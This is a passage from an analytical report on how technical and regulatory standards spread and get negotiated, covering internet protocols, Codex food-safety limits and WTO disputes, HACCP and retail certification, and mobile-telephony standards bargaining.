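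Two changes then made HTTPS cheaper for websites to adopt and gave them more reason to do so. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that opened to the public in December 2015, issued free certificates and automated their renewal. In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose from under half in 2015 to about four-fifths in 2020.

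Free certificates lowered c, and the warnings made staying unencrypted less attractive, which has the same effect as raising q. Site owners did not have to wait for one another, because browsers already supported HTTPS. But browsers had supported it since the 1990s, so being able to adopt a protocol independently is not enough to make it spread quickly. The two changes came too close together for us to separate their effects, and Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013 had already increased interest in encryption.

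DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the Domain Name System, which translates a site's name into its IP address. The signatures let a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, detect a forged answer. The IETF published the current version in 2005, and the operators of the system's top level began signing it in 2010. Owners have since signed only a few per cent of .com names, and about a third of internet users rely on resolvers that check signatures.

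DNSSEC had open specifications and free software, but it lacked both of Thaler and Aboba's main factors. Signing names and checking signatures each achieve little until the other is common. A signing mistake can also make a site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. HTTPS lowers q for DNSSEC, much as NAT does for IPv6, because an attacker who forges an address usually cannot present a valid certificate for the site.

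Registries in the Netherlands and Sweden gave the companies that sell domain names a discount for each name they signed, so the companies that did the work also benefited. About half or more of .nl and .se names now have signatures, although .com owners mostly ignore the same protocol.

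## Food safety codes, trade law and large buyers

Food producers can meet a residue limit without waiting for others to do so, but they often gain too little from it to bother. Trade law can encourage governments to adopt an international limit by making it harder to depart from one. Large buyers have sometimes succeeded where trade law failed, because they can refuse food that exceeds the limit.

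### How Codex sets a limit

The Codex Alimentarius Commission had 188 member states plus the EU in March 2025, according to FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025). The Commission's *About Codex texts* describes an eight-step procedure for setting standards. The Commission approves the work (step 1), the secretariat arranges a draft (2), governments comment (3) and a specialist committee revises the text (4). The Commission then reviews the draft (5), governments comment again (6), the committee revises it again (7), and the Commission adopts it (8). Member governments host the committees. For example, the United States runs the one on hygiene and China runs the one on additives. Members can also comment on how a standard would affect their economic interests, as the Turkish Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry notes.

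A committee of independent scientists first works out how much of a farm animal drug a person could safely eat every day. One such drug, ractopamine, is added to feed to make pigs leaner. In a study of six men, the highest dose with no effect on the heart was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The scientists divided this by a safety factor of 50 and rounded the result down to 1 microgram per kilogram a day, or 60 micrograms for a 60 kg adult.

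The committee then proposes limits for each kind of tissue. The WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives them as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. Someone who ate 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver and 50 g of kidney in a day, all at the limit, would take in 3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 micrograms of the drug. This total is well below 60 micrograms, though it leaves out the drug's breakdown products. The calculation's reliability depends on the study of six men, which the EU's food safety agency considered too small to support any limit.

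Codex cannot make anyone apply its texts. They bind producers only where a government writes them into national law, and until 1995 a government that ignored them faced almost no consequences.

### What trade law added in 1995

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) took effect when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in January 1995. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases, toxins and residues. It names Codex as the source of international standards for food, which gave Codex's voluntary texts a legal weight that some people now want for AI standards.

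The agreement requires governments to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist. If a rule conforms to the Codex text, the law presumes that it is necessary and consistent with trade rules. A government may choose stricter protection if it bases its rule on a risk assessment. If there is too little evidence for an assessment, it can act provisionally while it looks for more. An exporting country that thinks a rule is restricting its sales can demand an explanation and, if talks fail, bring a case.

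| What a government does | Its legal position | Example, with a Codex limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conforms to the standard | Presumed lawful, though a complainant may try to prove otherwise | A national limit of 10 |
| Uses part of the standard | No presumption, but the complainant must still make a case | The limit for muscle but not the one for kidney |
| Chooses its own stricter level | Lawful if a risk assessment supports it | A complete ban |

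Codex limits now mattered more, so governments had more reason to fight over them. In July 1995, six months after the agreement took effect, the Commission adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*, a campaign group's response to the later ruling, calls these standards particularly controversial. The agreement was only part of the cause of the conflict, since Codex had already voted down hormone limits in 1991.

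### Europe loses twice and complies once

The EU had banned imports of hormone-treated beef since 1989, partly because of a scare over DES. Farmers had used this synthetic hormone illegally in French veal, and many people blamed it for hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* notes that European farmers also feared competition from cheaper American beef. About two-thirds of American cattle receive growth hormones, and in the largest feedlots nearly all do.

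The United States and Canada brought WTO cases in 1996. A panel of judges ruled in 1997 that the EU's rules had to provide the same level of protection as the Codex standards, which existed for five of the six hormones. On appeal in January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading. It reasoned that Codex texts are recommendations, and that governments would have said so clearly if they had meant to make them compulsory. It also held that a country has a right to choose its own level of protection, and doesn't have to justify that choice as an exception to the rules.

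The EU still lost, because its ban did not rest on a risk assessment. It kept the ban, so from July 1999 the United States imposed sanctions worth $116.8 million and Canada imposed sanctions worth C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The EU commissioned new studies, made the ban on one hormone permanent in 2003 and the bans on the other five provisional, and declared that it had complied. The United States and Canada disagreed. In 2008 a mixed ruling allowed both the American sanctions and the EU ban to continue.

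A deal in 2009 ended the stalemate for a while. The EU agreed to open a duty-free quota, which later grew to 45,000 tonnes a year, for beef raised without the hormones, and the United States suspended its tariffs. Australia, Uruguay and Argentina then filled much of the quota, so in 2016 the United States moved to restore the tariffs. By 2019, twenty years after the ruling, the exporters were adapting to the European rule, and the EU reserved most of the quota for American beef.

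The sardine case turned out differently. It fell under a parallel agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers matters such as labelling and also requires governments to use international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU allowed only one species, from the Atlantic and Mediterranean, to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which sold a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, complained in March 2001 that a Codex standard allowed the name for its fish too, according to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The EU wanted the fish sold as pilchards or sprats, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Peru gains victory over EU sardine labelling* (2002).

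Peru won the case. According to InforMEA's summary, the Appellate Body also held that a standard can count as international even if the body that wrote it did not approve it by consensus. In 2003 the EU changed its rule so that canners could sell the Peruvian fish as sardines if the label also gave the species.

The two agreements apply similar legal pressure, so the difference probably lies in how politically difficult compliance would have been. A longer name on a tin upset a few canners. Lifting the hormone ban would have meant overruling consumers already frightened by mad cow disease and exposing beef farmers to new competition. A government that keeps its rule after losing a WTO case can face trade retaliation, which a rich government may decide to accept. Retaliation also became less certain after December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had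 blocked new appointments. A government that lost a case after that could appeal to a body unable to hear it.

### Sixty-nine votes to sixty-seven

The ruling in the sardine case meant that a standard adopted by a contested vote could carry full legal weight. Such a standard for ractopamine would have been useful to meat exporters. By 2010 the ractopamine limits had reached the last of the eight steps, but the Commission could not agree to adopt them. According to the session report reproduced by the University of Reading, the Commission's chairperson gathered 11 members, including the United States, the EU, China and Brazil, to look for a compromise. They did not find one, and the 2011 session also ended without a decision.

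In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. The EU asked for a secret ballot, which the members approved by 92 to 41. They then agreed by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits, and adopted them by 69 to 67 (USDA, *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2012). Seven delegations abstained, so the limits passed with the support of 48% of those that took part.

The limits suited the United States, Brazil and Canada, which export meat and allowed ractopamine. A Codex limit would make it easier to challenge countries that banned the drug, as Food Safety News explained at the time in *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) also lists Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines as supporters. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) lists China, Russia, India, Turkey,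 Iran and Egypt on the EU's side. Nobody can check either list because the ballot was secret.

The American delegation said that the scientists had settled everything except a limit for lung tissue, and that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns. The EU said its own scientists could not rule out a risk to health. The science was less settled than the Americans suggested. Kidneys may contain nine times as much of the drug as muscle. That matters more in countries where people eat a lot of offal, and China bought about 55% of American exports of pork offal and similar cuts in 2024. But the EU had also signalled that evidence would not change its vote. It argued against assessing a similar drug, zilpaterol, because the EU would block any resulting limit. Codex assessed zilpaterol anyway and adopted limits in 2023, again by a vote.

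Both sides said they disliked deciding by vote. The United States wanted voting to remain a rare exception, and the Council of the European Union (2012) regretted that Codex had adopted a standard by a majority of two. The Commission said that a universal standard needs universal acceptance. This was self-serving, because the Commission had itself withheld acceptance, but it turned out to be a fair forecast.

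### After the vote

The EU and China kept their bans. In a trade deal of January 2020, China promised to carry out a risk assessment of the drug, but more than five years later it had not done so, according to the National Pork Producers Council's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025). The Council lobbies for American pig farmers and is listing their complaints, but the bans are a matter of public record. Thailand still had no limit for the drug. South Korea went further and in January 2024 stopped accepting Codex limits for veterinary drugs in meat, milk and eggs. It now applies only its own limits.

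The vote did not lead to a second hormones case, although Alemanno and Capodieci, in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, had expected it to set off another endless transatlantic trade dispute. American exporters instead pressed for change country by country, most clearly in Taiwan. Under American pressure, Taiwan accepted the Codex level for beef within months of the vote and set limits for pork in 2021. It then labelled pork by country of origin and later began to test every batch. An agreement reported in The National Provisioner's *US pork secures Taiwan access* (2026) replaced that testing with inspection rates that depend on an exporter's record. The Codex limit gave negotiators a number to ask for, and Taiwan might have resisted longer without it.

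Meanwhile, American farmers were giving up ractopamine. In 2019 African swine fever killed much of China's pig herd, and Chinese buyers needed imports. That October, Tyson Foods said that from February 2020 it would stop buying pigs raised with the drug (Reuters, *Tyson bans ractopamine from its U.S. hog supply*, 2019). JBS USA had announced the same change earlier that month, and Smithfield, which has a Chinese owner, already raised its own pigs without ractopamine.

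Packers could have kept separate supply chains for China and for everyone else, but that would have cost more than giving up the drug. An analyst quoted by The Columbian estimated that if every American supplier stopped using it, output would fall by 110 million pounds a year, about 0.4% of the country's pork. The Meat Institute, another American lobby, says that farmers now produce all pork bound for China under ractopamine-free programmes. China still checks the pork, and the institute complains that it has suspended plants from exporting after a single positive test.

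The international standard allows 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, but the largest American packers work to a Chinese rule that allows none. The majority at Codex could publish a limit but could not force importers to accept it, so China could still refuse to buy meat that broke its own rule.

### From space food to the hamburger

Another Codex text spread far more widely, and it began with the demands of one customer, NASA. Around 1960 the food company Pillsbury started making food for NASA's astronauts, who could not risk food poisoning in orbit. Testing the finished food was no use, because if one pack in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory has to open about 3,000 packs to have a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one, and opened packs cannot be sent into space. Pillsbury, NASA and a US Army laboratory therefore looked for the points in production where something could go wrong,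 and controlled those.

The method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. It has seven parts. A cook making hamburgers, for instance, lists the hazards, such as bacteria inside the meat, and finds the step that removes them, which is cooking. The staff set a limit for that step, for example 68°C at the centre of the burger for 15 seconds. They measure the temperature and have a rule for what to do with a burger that falls short. Finally, they check from time to time that the system works, and keep records.

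Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971, and American regulators soon applied its ideas to canned food after cases of botulism. For meat they kept the old system, in which inspectors looked at, touched and smelled each carcass. Nobody can see or smell *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain of bacteria that can cause kidney failure.

In early 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill with the E. coli strain O157:H7, and four children died. In 1994 the US Department of Agriculture made it illegal to sell ground beef containing the strain. In July 1996 it required HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) plans in all meat and poultry plants under federal inspection, starting with large plants in 1998 and ending with very small ones in 2000. Since 2006 the EU has required nearly all food businesses except farms to have procedures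 based on HACCP.

A disaster seems to speed up whatever response is already prepared. The same strain had already caused outbreaks from fast-food hamburgers in 1982, and no such rule followed. By 1993 the method had been ready for two decades and an expert panel of the National Academy of Sciences had endorsed it, so officials who wanted reform could use it right away. Crises can also make countries' rules diverge, as when the DES scare led Europe away from the limits that Codex later adopted. Because people remember the disasters that changed a law better than those that did not, crises may appear to spread standards more reliably than they do.

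HACCP may also have spread because it lets each business identify its own hazards and each government keep its own limits. The EU and the United States could both make it compulsory without having to agree on residue limits, which would have been difficult.

### Supermarkets write their own rules

European retailers had their own reasons to ask more of suppliers than the law required. Under Britain's Food Safety Act of 1990, a shop accused of selling unsafe food could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions, and an audit of its suppliers was good evidence of this. In 1997 a group of European retailers began work on EUREPGAP, a common standard for farms that was renamed GLOBALG.A.P. in 2007. It covers pesticide use, hygiene, record-keeping and working conditions, and outside inspectors check farms against it.

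Soon there were many such schemes, and a factory that supplied several chains might face a separate audit for each. Retailers set up the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in 2000 to deal with this. GFSI compares private schemes with a common benchmark but does not certify anyone itself. Retailers can then accept a certificate from any scheme that passes. This is a private counterpart of mutual recognition between countries. If a factory supplies eight chains that each require a $5,000 audit, one certificate that all eight accept cuts the bill from $40,000 to $5,000. In 2008 Walmart told suppliers of its own-brand food in the United States to obtain a certificate under one of these schemes.

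A supplier gets the certificate a large buyer requires if it costs less than the contract is worth. Certification therefore becomes compulsory in practice for anyone who wants to sell to such buyers, although no parliament voted to require it.

Exporting countries have found it hard to challenge private rules under trade law. In 2005 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines complained to the WTO's food safety committee that its banana growers faced stricter requirements from EUREPGAP than from governments. Under the SPS Agreement, governments must take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them" to ensure that private bodies comply with the agreement, but WTO members have never agreed whether this duty covers a supermarket's purchasing rules.

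### Effects on trade and small farms

Economists have tried to measure how such standards affect trade, and a forecast and a later check on the same hazard gave opposite results. Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *Saving Two in a Billion*, studied the EU's plan for strict common limits on aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces in nuts and grain. They used trade between 15 European and nine African countries from 1989 to 1998 to estimate how exports respond to stricter limits. They predicted that, compared with an international standard, the EU's limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64%, or $670 million. The limits would also prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or roughly one death every two years in the EU of that time.

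Xiong and Beghin (2012), in *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?*, studied African groundnut exports after the EU tightened its aflatoxin limits in 2002. They found no significant effect, and thought domestic supply problems held exporters back more. The first study also covered other products, so this finding does not refute all of it. But Xiong and Beghin measured trade after the change, which makes their study the better guide for groundnuts.

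The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's more recent *Veterinary Drug Residue Regulations in Major U.S. Export Markets* measures how far national limits differ from Codex. Its index is zero where a country's limits match Codex, positive where they are stricter and negative where they are laxer. The index covers only legal limits, so a country can score zero and still test very little meat.

Private certification worries small farmers more than residue limits do, because a farm with half a hectare pays for much the same records and inspections as a large one. In Kenya, exporters stopped buying from many small vegetable growers in the mid-2000s as European retailers began to ask for EUREPGAP certificates. Such exclusion is avoidable, as in Madagascar, where a single exporter sold vegetables to European supermarkets and had contracts with almost 10,000 small farms. Minten, Randrianarison and Swinnen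 (2009), in *Global Retail Chains and Poor Farmers*, surveyed farmers who supplied this exporter and found that they had more stable incomes and shorter hungry seasons. The contracts were not assigned at random, so these farmers may have had advantages to begin with. The exporter also supplied seed, fertiliser and close supervision, and few of the farms could have met the standard without that help.

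### Certificates and safer food

The American meat rule allows a rough test of whether HACCP made food safer, because the government measured bacteria as well as checking paperwork. Salmonella was found on 20% of chicken carcasses before the rule and on about 11% in the first year of testing at large plants. There was no comparison group, and plants knew the tests were coming, but a fall of nearly half in so short a time is unlikely to be due to chance.

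The results for illness were less encouraging. In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that infections with *E. coli* O157 had fallen by nearly half in about 15 years, while salmonella infections had not fallen. People also catch salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pets, so cleaner chicken may have prevented some cases while cases from other sources rose. The 1994 ban and testing by large buyers may have contributed as much to the fall in *E. coli* infections as HACCP plans did. The figures are evidence of a benefit for some hazards, but they do not show how much of it came from the standard.

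A plant can also have a plan on file and still sell contaminated meat. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef for school lunches, failed the government's salmonella tests three times. When the Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, the company sued. In 2001 an appeals court ruled that the department could not shut a plant solely for failing those tests, because the bacteria might have arrived with the meat.

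Private audits have missed serious food safety hazards. In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America infected more than 700 people with salmonella and killed nine. An outside auditor had rated the company's Georgia plant "superior" in 2008. In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people, weeks after an auditor gave the farm's packing shed 96 points out of 100. These cases came to light because people died, so they don't show how often audits fail.

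The peanut company's audit points to a problem of incentives. The company paid for the audit, which its customers required, and the auditor told it about the visit in advance. Nestlé had paid to send its own inspectors to the same plant in 2002 and decided not to buy from it.

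## Bargaining over whose standard is chosen

Walmart could demand a food safety certificate because its suppliers needed its orders. When the parties are of similar size, none can impose a choice on the rest. They may all prefer a common standard to none but disagree about which one, because each already makes products to its own design or owns patents on it.

### Why both sides hold out

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes this conflict as a game between two players. Suppose firm 1 has developed design X and firm 2 has developed design Y. If each keeps its own design, their products do not work together and each firm earns 4. If both adopt the same design, each earns 6, and the firm whose design is chosen earns another 3. The first number in each cell is firm 1's payoff.

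| | Firm 2 adopts X | Firm 2 adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts X** | 9, 6 | 4, 4 |
| **Firm 1 adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 6, 9 |

Once both firms are on X, or both on Y, neither gains by leaving, because even the firm that preferred the other standard gets 6, compared with 4 alone. But each firm would rather the other gave way. In the earlier examples of waiting, firms held back because they did not know what the others wanted. More information does not help here because each firm already knows what the other wants.

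Farrell and Simcoe describe the result as a war of attrition, in which each side argues for its own design, or just holds out, until one concedes. Suppose each month without a standard costs each firm 0.3 in lost sales. With a prize of 3, holding out for another month is worthwhile if the chance that the rival gives in during that month is above 0.3/3, or 10%. Each firm has to be unpredictable, because if its rival knew when it would give in, the rival would wait. If both firms reason this way, each gives in with a probability of just under 10% a month, and the deadlock lasts about four and a half months on average. Doubling the prize to 6 roughly doubles the delay, to nine and a half months.

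The delay also uses up nearly all of the prize. Each firm ends up with 6.1 on average, only slightly more than the 6 it could have had by giving in on the first day.

### Committees against markets

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways to resolve this conflict. In a committee, the firms talk and nobody commits until they agree. In a market, either firm can commit by launching a product, and the other then does best to follow. But both may launch at once and end up with incompatible products. Farrell and Saloner found that committees are slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and that they do better overall even after accounting for the delay.

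The numbers above give the same result if the firms make their decisions once a month:

| | Committee | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 4.5 months | 0.2 months |
| Chance of ending up incompatible | 0% | 46% |
| Average payoff to each firm, after the cost of delay | 6.1 | 5.8 |

The committee never fails in this example, but only because neither firm can walk out. Farrell and Saloner also examined a case in which firms negotiate but may launch a product at any time. In their model, the threat of a launch improves the outcome. A launch can end a deadlock, and the talks make it less likely that both firms launch together. The IETF works somewhat like this, since it wants working software as well as rough consensus.

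### How money slowed the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) used the IETF's public archives to test whether higher commercial stakes slow agreement. The share of IETF participants who worked for private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Over the same period, standards took longer and longer to finish.

Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. To measure the stakes, he calculated the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

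Simply comparing groups with many suits to groups with few could mislead, because commercially important problems may also be technically harder. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental papers as a control. These go through the same review as standards, often in the same groups, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the control papers took 595. If commercial conflict causes delay, that gap should widen as the share of suits rises.

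Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other papers. The commercial share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or roughly eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for authors moving contested drafts off the standards track. The total delay could therefore be anywhere from five months to a year, but Simcoe found a delay in every version of the analysis.

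The effect was largest for applications and transport, where firms were building new products, and small or absent for the long-settled protocols underneath. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about a further five months, though this result is less robust. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, since they cannot offer a patent licence or support in another committee. A measure of the patents held by the firms in each group was not clearly related to the gap, perhaps because few of those patents covered the group's standard.

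The study measures delay rather than harm. In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because designs improve while the committee argues. It becomes excessive only when members have conflicting interests and no easy way to compensate the losers.

### Four routes to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four routes: committees, markets, a powerful party that imposes its choice, and converters.

| Route | Main advantage | Main risk | Example |
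|---|---|---|---|
| Standards war | Speed, and a test of what buyers want | Buyers wait, or own the losing product | Blu-ray against HD-DVD |
| Negotiation in a standards body | Careful comparison of designs | Deadlock | The IETF |
| A dominant firm, customer or government decides | Speed | A poor or self-serving choice | The US switch to digital television |
| Converters, or support for several standards | Nobody gives up their own system | Imperfect links, which a rival may block | Shops that accept several payment cards |

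Atari ran into the last of these risks when it built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games. Nintendo blocked the converter by asserting its rights over a chip in each new game.

Negotiation seems to be the most common route in computing. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study that found about 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop. Single companies had written 20% of them, consortia 44% and formal standards bodies 36%. The study counted standards without weighing their importance. Farrell and Simcoe also warn that there is hardly any evidence on how well the four routes perform compared with each other.

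These routes can also be combined, as when the makers of rival fast modems fought a standards war and then ended it in an ITU committee. Farrell and Simcoe's model suggests that a neutral outsider with the power to end a deadlock often gets a better result than a committee left to itself, even if the outsider knows less about the technology than the members.

### Do unified countries win?

Countries as well as firms bargain over standards, and countries do so mostly through ISO and the IEC. Büthe and Mattli (2010) argue in *Standards for global markets* that a country's influence there depends less on its wealth or power than on how it organises standard-setting at home. Each country has one member body and one vote, so its firms need to agree on a single position. They also need to hear about a proposal early, because committees settle the main principles of a standard early and rarely return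 to them.

European countries usually have one national standards body, with branches much like those of ISO. These bodies can also agree on a common position in CEN or CENELEC before international negotiations. The United States has several hundred organisations that write standards, and many depend on income from selling them. These organisations compete with each other and share what they know about international work only with their own members.

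In 2001 and 2002 Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The managers worked in five industries: chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. About a third replied, giving 1,385 responses.

| Answer | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
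| Think standards should be international first | 52% | 93% |
| Know of a new ISO or IEC standard by the public comment stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national body to act for them | 3% | 16% |

The third row matters most, because public comment is the last point at which a firm can change the text. American firms also found, more often than European ones, that the first draft of a new standard differed from what they already did. After adjusting for exports, switching costs and other differences, Büthe and Mattli estimated that a European firm was almost 7 percentage points more likely than an American one to be "often" involved. Few American or European firms asked their government for help.

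All these answers are self-reported. The United States is the only fragmented country in the sample, so anything else peculiar to it could also explain the difference. American standards interests offer another explanation, complaining that European countries vote as a bloc in ISO and the IEC, where the United States has a single vote (AICGS, 2011). Bloc voting at the final ballot would not explain why American firms heard about proposals later, but it could explain some of their dislike of the system.

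In finance, the positions are reversed. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli report that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards, where American institutions are unified and European ones are not. This makes it less likely that Europe prevails in every area. But Büthe and Mattli are summarising their own book, and the comparison covers only two areas.

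The survey was also done before China greatly increased its participation and leadership in ISO and the IEC, as reported in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*.

### China's wireless security standard

National unity was not enough to make WAPI, China's own method of securing wireless networks, succeed. WAPI did not do well even though China had a single national standards body and strong government support when it promoted the standard.

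China had reason to want better security than WEP, the seriously flawed method Wi-Fi used at the time. In May 2003 it issued two WAPI standards that were to become compulsory that December. It then postponed the deadline to June 2004 and published a list of Chinese companies with which foreign manufacturers would have to work. This timeline comes from *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), written on behalf of an American industry lobby that opposed the plan. Foreign firms objected to handing technology to companies that might become their competitors.

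In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative (USTR) wrote jointly to the Chinese government. They argued that no other country required one particular encryption standard for ordinary consumers, and that the forced partnerships appeared to break China's WTO commitments. On 21 April China suspended the WAPI requirement indefinitely. According to USTR, it also promised to revise the standard in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms.

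In October 2005, China next submitted WAPI to ISO for a fast-track vote, alongside 802.11i, a new Wi-Fi security method from the IEEE, a US-based engineers' association. In March 2006, 22% of ISO's members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i, according to InformationWeek. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reports that eight of 25 members, or 32%, supported WAPI, so the two reports may cover different groups of voters. Both figures are far below the two-thirds that ISO's rules require.

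Some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed its encryption algorithms. Others noted that it did not work with existing Wi-Fi. Each side accused the other of bad faith. Tech Monitor reported that, according to an IEEE document, Chinese delegates had refused anything short of full approval and had walked out of a meeting in Germany. The Chinese group behind WAPI claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters (InformationWeek, *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*).

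The vote supports one part of Büthe and Mattli's argument and limits another, because early involvement seems to matter more than unity. China was united, but it brought a finished text to a committee whose members had already invested in something else. Pressure from the American government stopped a law inside China, but it is harder to say whether it changed any votes at ISO, where the technical objections were strong enough by themselves to defeat the text.

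WAPI survived in China, where regulators from about 2009 approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple added WAPI to the iPhones it sold there. Supporting both standards cost phone makers little, but it gave nobody outside China a reason to use WAPI.

### From three mobile standards to one

The same countries had a similar conflict over mobile telephony, but it eventually ended in a common standard. In the late 1980s European operators and governments committed to a single digital system, GSM, while the United States let each operator choose. The world market was first divided between GSM and related standards on one side and CDMA, a method developed by the American firm Qualcomm, on the other. The Chinese government had noticed that GSM helped make Ericsson and Nokia global companies.

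The ITU hoped for one third-generation (3G) standard but by 2000 had approved five radio designs. Three mattered commercially. European and Japanese firms backed W-CDMA, Qualcomm backed CDMA2000, and China backed TD-SCDMA. In the April 2004 talks that suspended WAPI, China also promised "technology neutrality" for 3G, as InternetNews' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline* reported. In January 2009 China gave each of its three large operators a different standard. China Mobile, the largest, received TD-SCDMA, which few phones supported at first.

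The three camps settled on one standard in the next generation. Verizon, the largest American operator on Qualcomm's system, chose the European-led successor, LTE, in 2007, and Qualcomm dropped its own rival design a year later. LTE included a version that suited China Mobile's radio frequencies. 5G had only one serious candidate from the start. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India, developed it and finished the first version in December 2017.

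The payoff table helps explain why this worked. Shared markets raised the value of agreement. A phone maker could sell one design almost everywhere, and an operator's customers could use their phones abroad. With three standards, phones needed extra parts and each network had fewer suppliers.

A firm whose design is rejected for one part of a standard can partly make up for the loss by collecting royalties on its patents in other parts. This works only if the patent owners agree on terms. In 1998 a patent dispute between Ericsson and Qualcomm threatened the whole family of 3G designs, which the ITU said it would drop unless the two firms settled. In March 1999 they agreed to license their patents to each other, and Ericsson bought Qualcomm's network equipment business.

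A standard as large as 5G also has many parts that companies can trade. In 2016 engineers disagreed about how to correct errors in radio signals. They chose one method, supported by Qualcomm and others, for users' data and another, supported by Huawei, for the signals that control the connection. Such bargains are easier when companies' engineers negotiate, as they do in 3GPP, than when officials lead, as they did in the first US–China talks on AI, in 2024.

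Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed, because they all grew stronger at the same time. Shared markets probably mattered most, because they gave Verizon and Qualcomm a reason to move to LTE even though no government or committee could have forced them to.

### The Huawei exception

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei, one of the largest contributors to the 5G standard, on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it with American technology. Lawyers were unsure whether explaining a technical proposal in a meeting with Huawei's engineers counted as supplying technology, so some American firms held back while Huawei kept taking part. The rule was meant to weaken Huawei, but it was reducing American influence over the standard.

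In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rule to let American firms share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence, provided they did so to develop or revise a standard in a recognised body. In 2022 the department extended the exception to other organisations on the Entity List and to some software.

The department tightened its restrictions on selling chips to Huawei that same summer, so the exception did not signal better relations. The US government let American engineers keep taking part in standards meetings because leaving would have hurt American firms without removing Huawei. Büthe and Mattli had earlier put the point as "you have to play to win".

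This is good evidence that technical work can survive a serious political dispute, but the conditions were favourable. Firms in both countries already sold products built to 3GPP's standards, and the text they were negotiating was public, so the exception revealed few secrets.

### Who gains from agreement

A common standard can also protect the firms that wrote it, most clearly through their patents. Suppose a patented method is worth $1 more per phone than the best alternative. Before a committee chooses a standard, the patent's owner can charge at most $1 per phone. Once manufacturers have built their phones around the method and switching would cost them $10 a phone, the owner could demand up to $11, which economists call hold-up.

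Many standards bodies therefore require members to disclose relevant patents and to license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Farrell and Simcoe note that "reasonable" is hard to enforce and that the promise does not bind firms outside the body. Patents disclosed this way also end up in court unusually often.

The royalty rates that Qualcomm, Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei have published for 5G patents add up to roughly $24 on a $400 phone. Firms usually negotiate lower rates, and those with their own patents can license them in exchange. The burden is heaviest for new manufacturers with no patents, which have to pay in cash. The US government also benefits from this system, though it seldom says so. In July 2020, while Huawei was on the Entity List, Qualcomm announced that Huawei would pay it about $1.8 billion to settle past royalties.

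Incumbents can also gain without patents. Farrell and Simcoe describe firms that tried to delay a standard because a rival was further ahead in building products for it. They also cite a claim that Intel published one part of the USB 2.0 specification but withheld details that rival chip makers needed. Other researchers see Intel's work on USB as a generous effort to enlarge the market, and the same facts fit both accounts.

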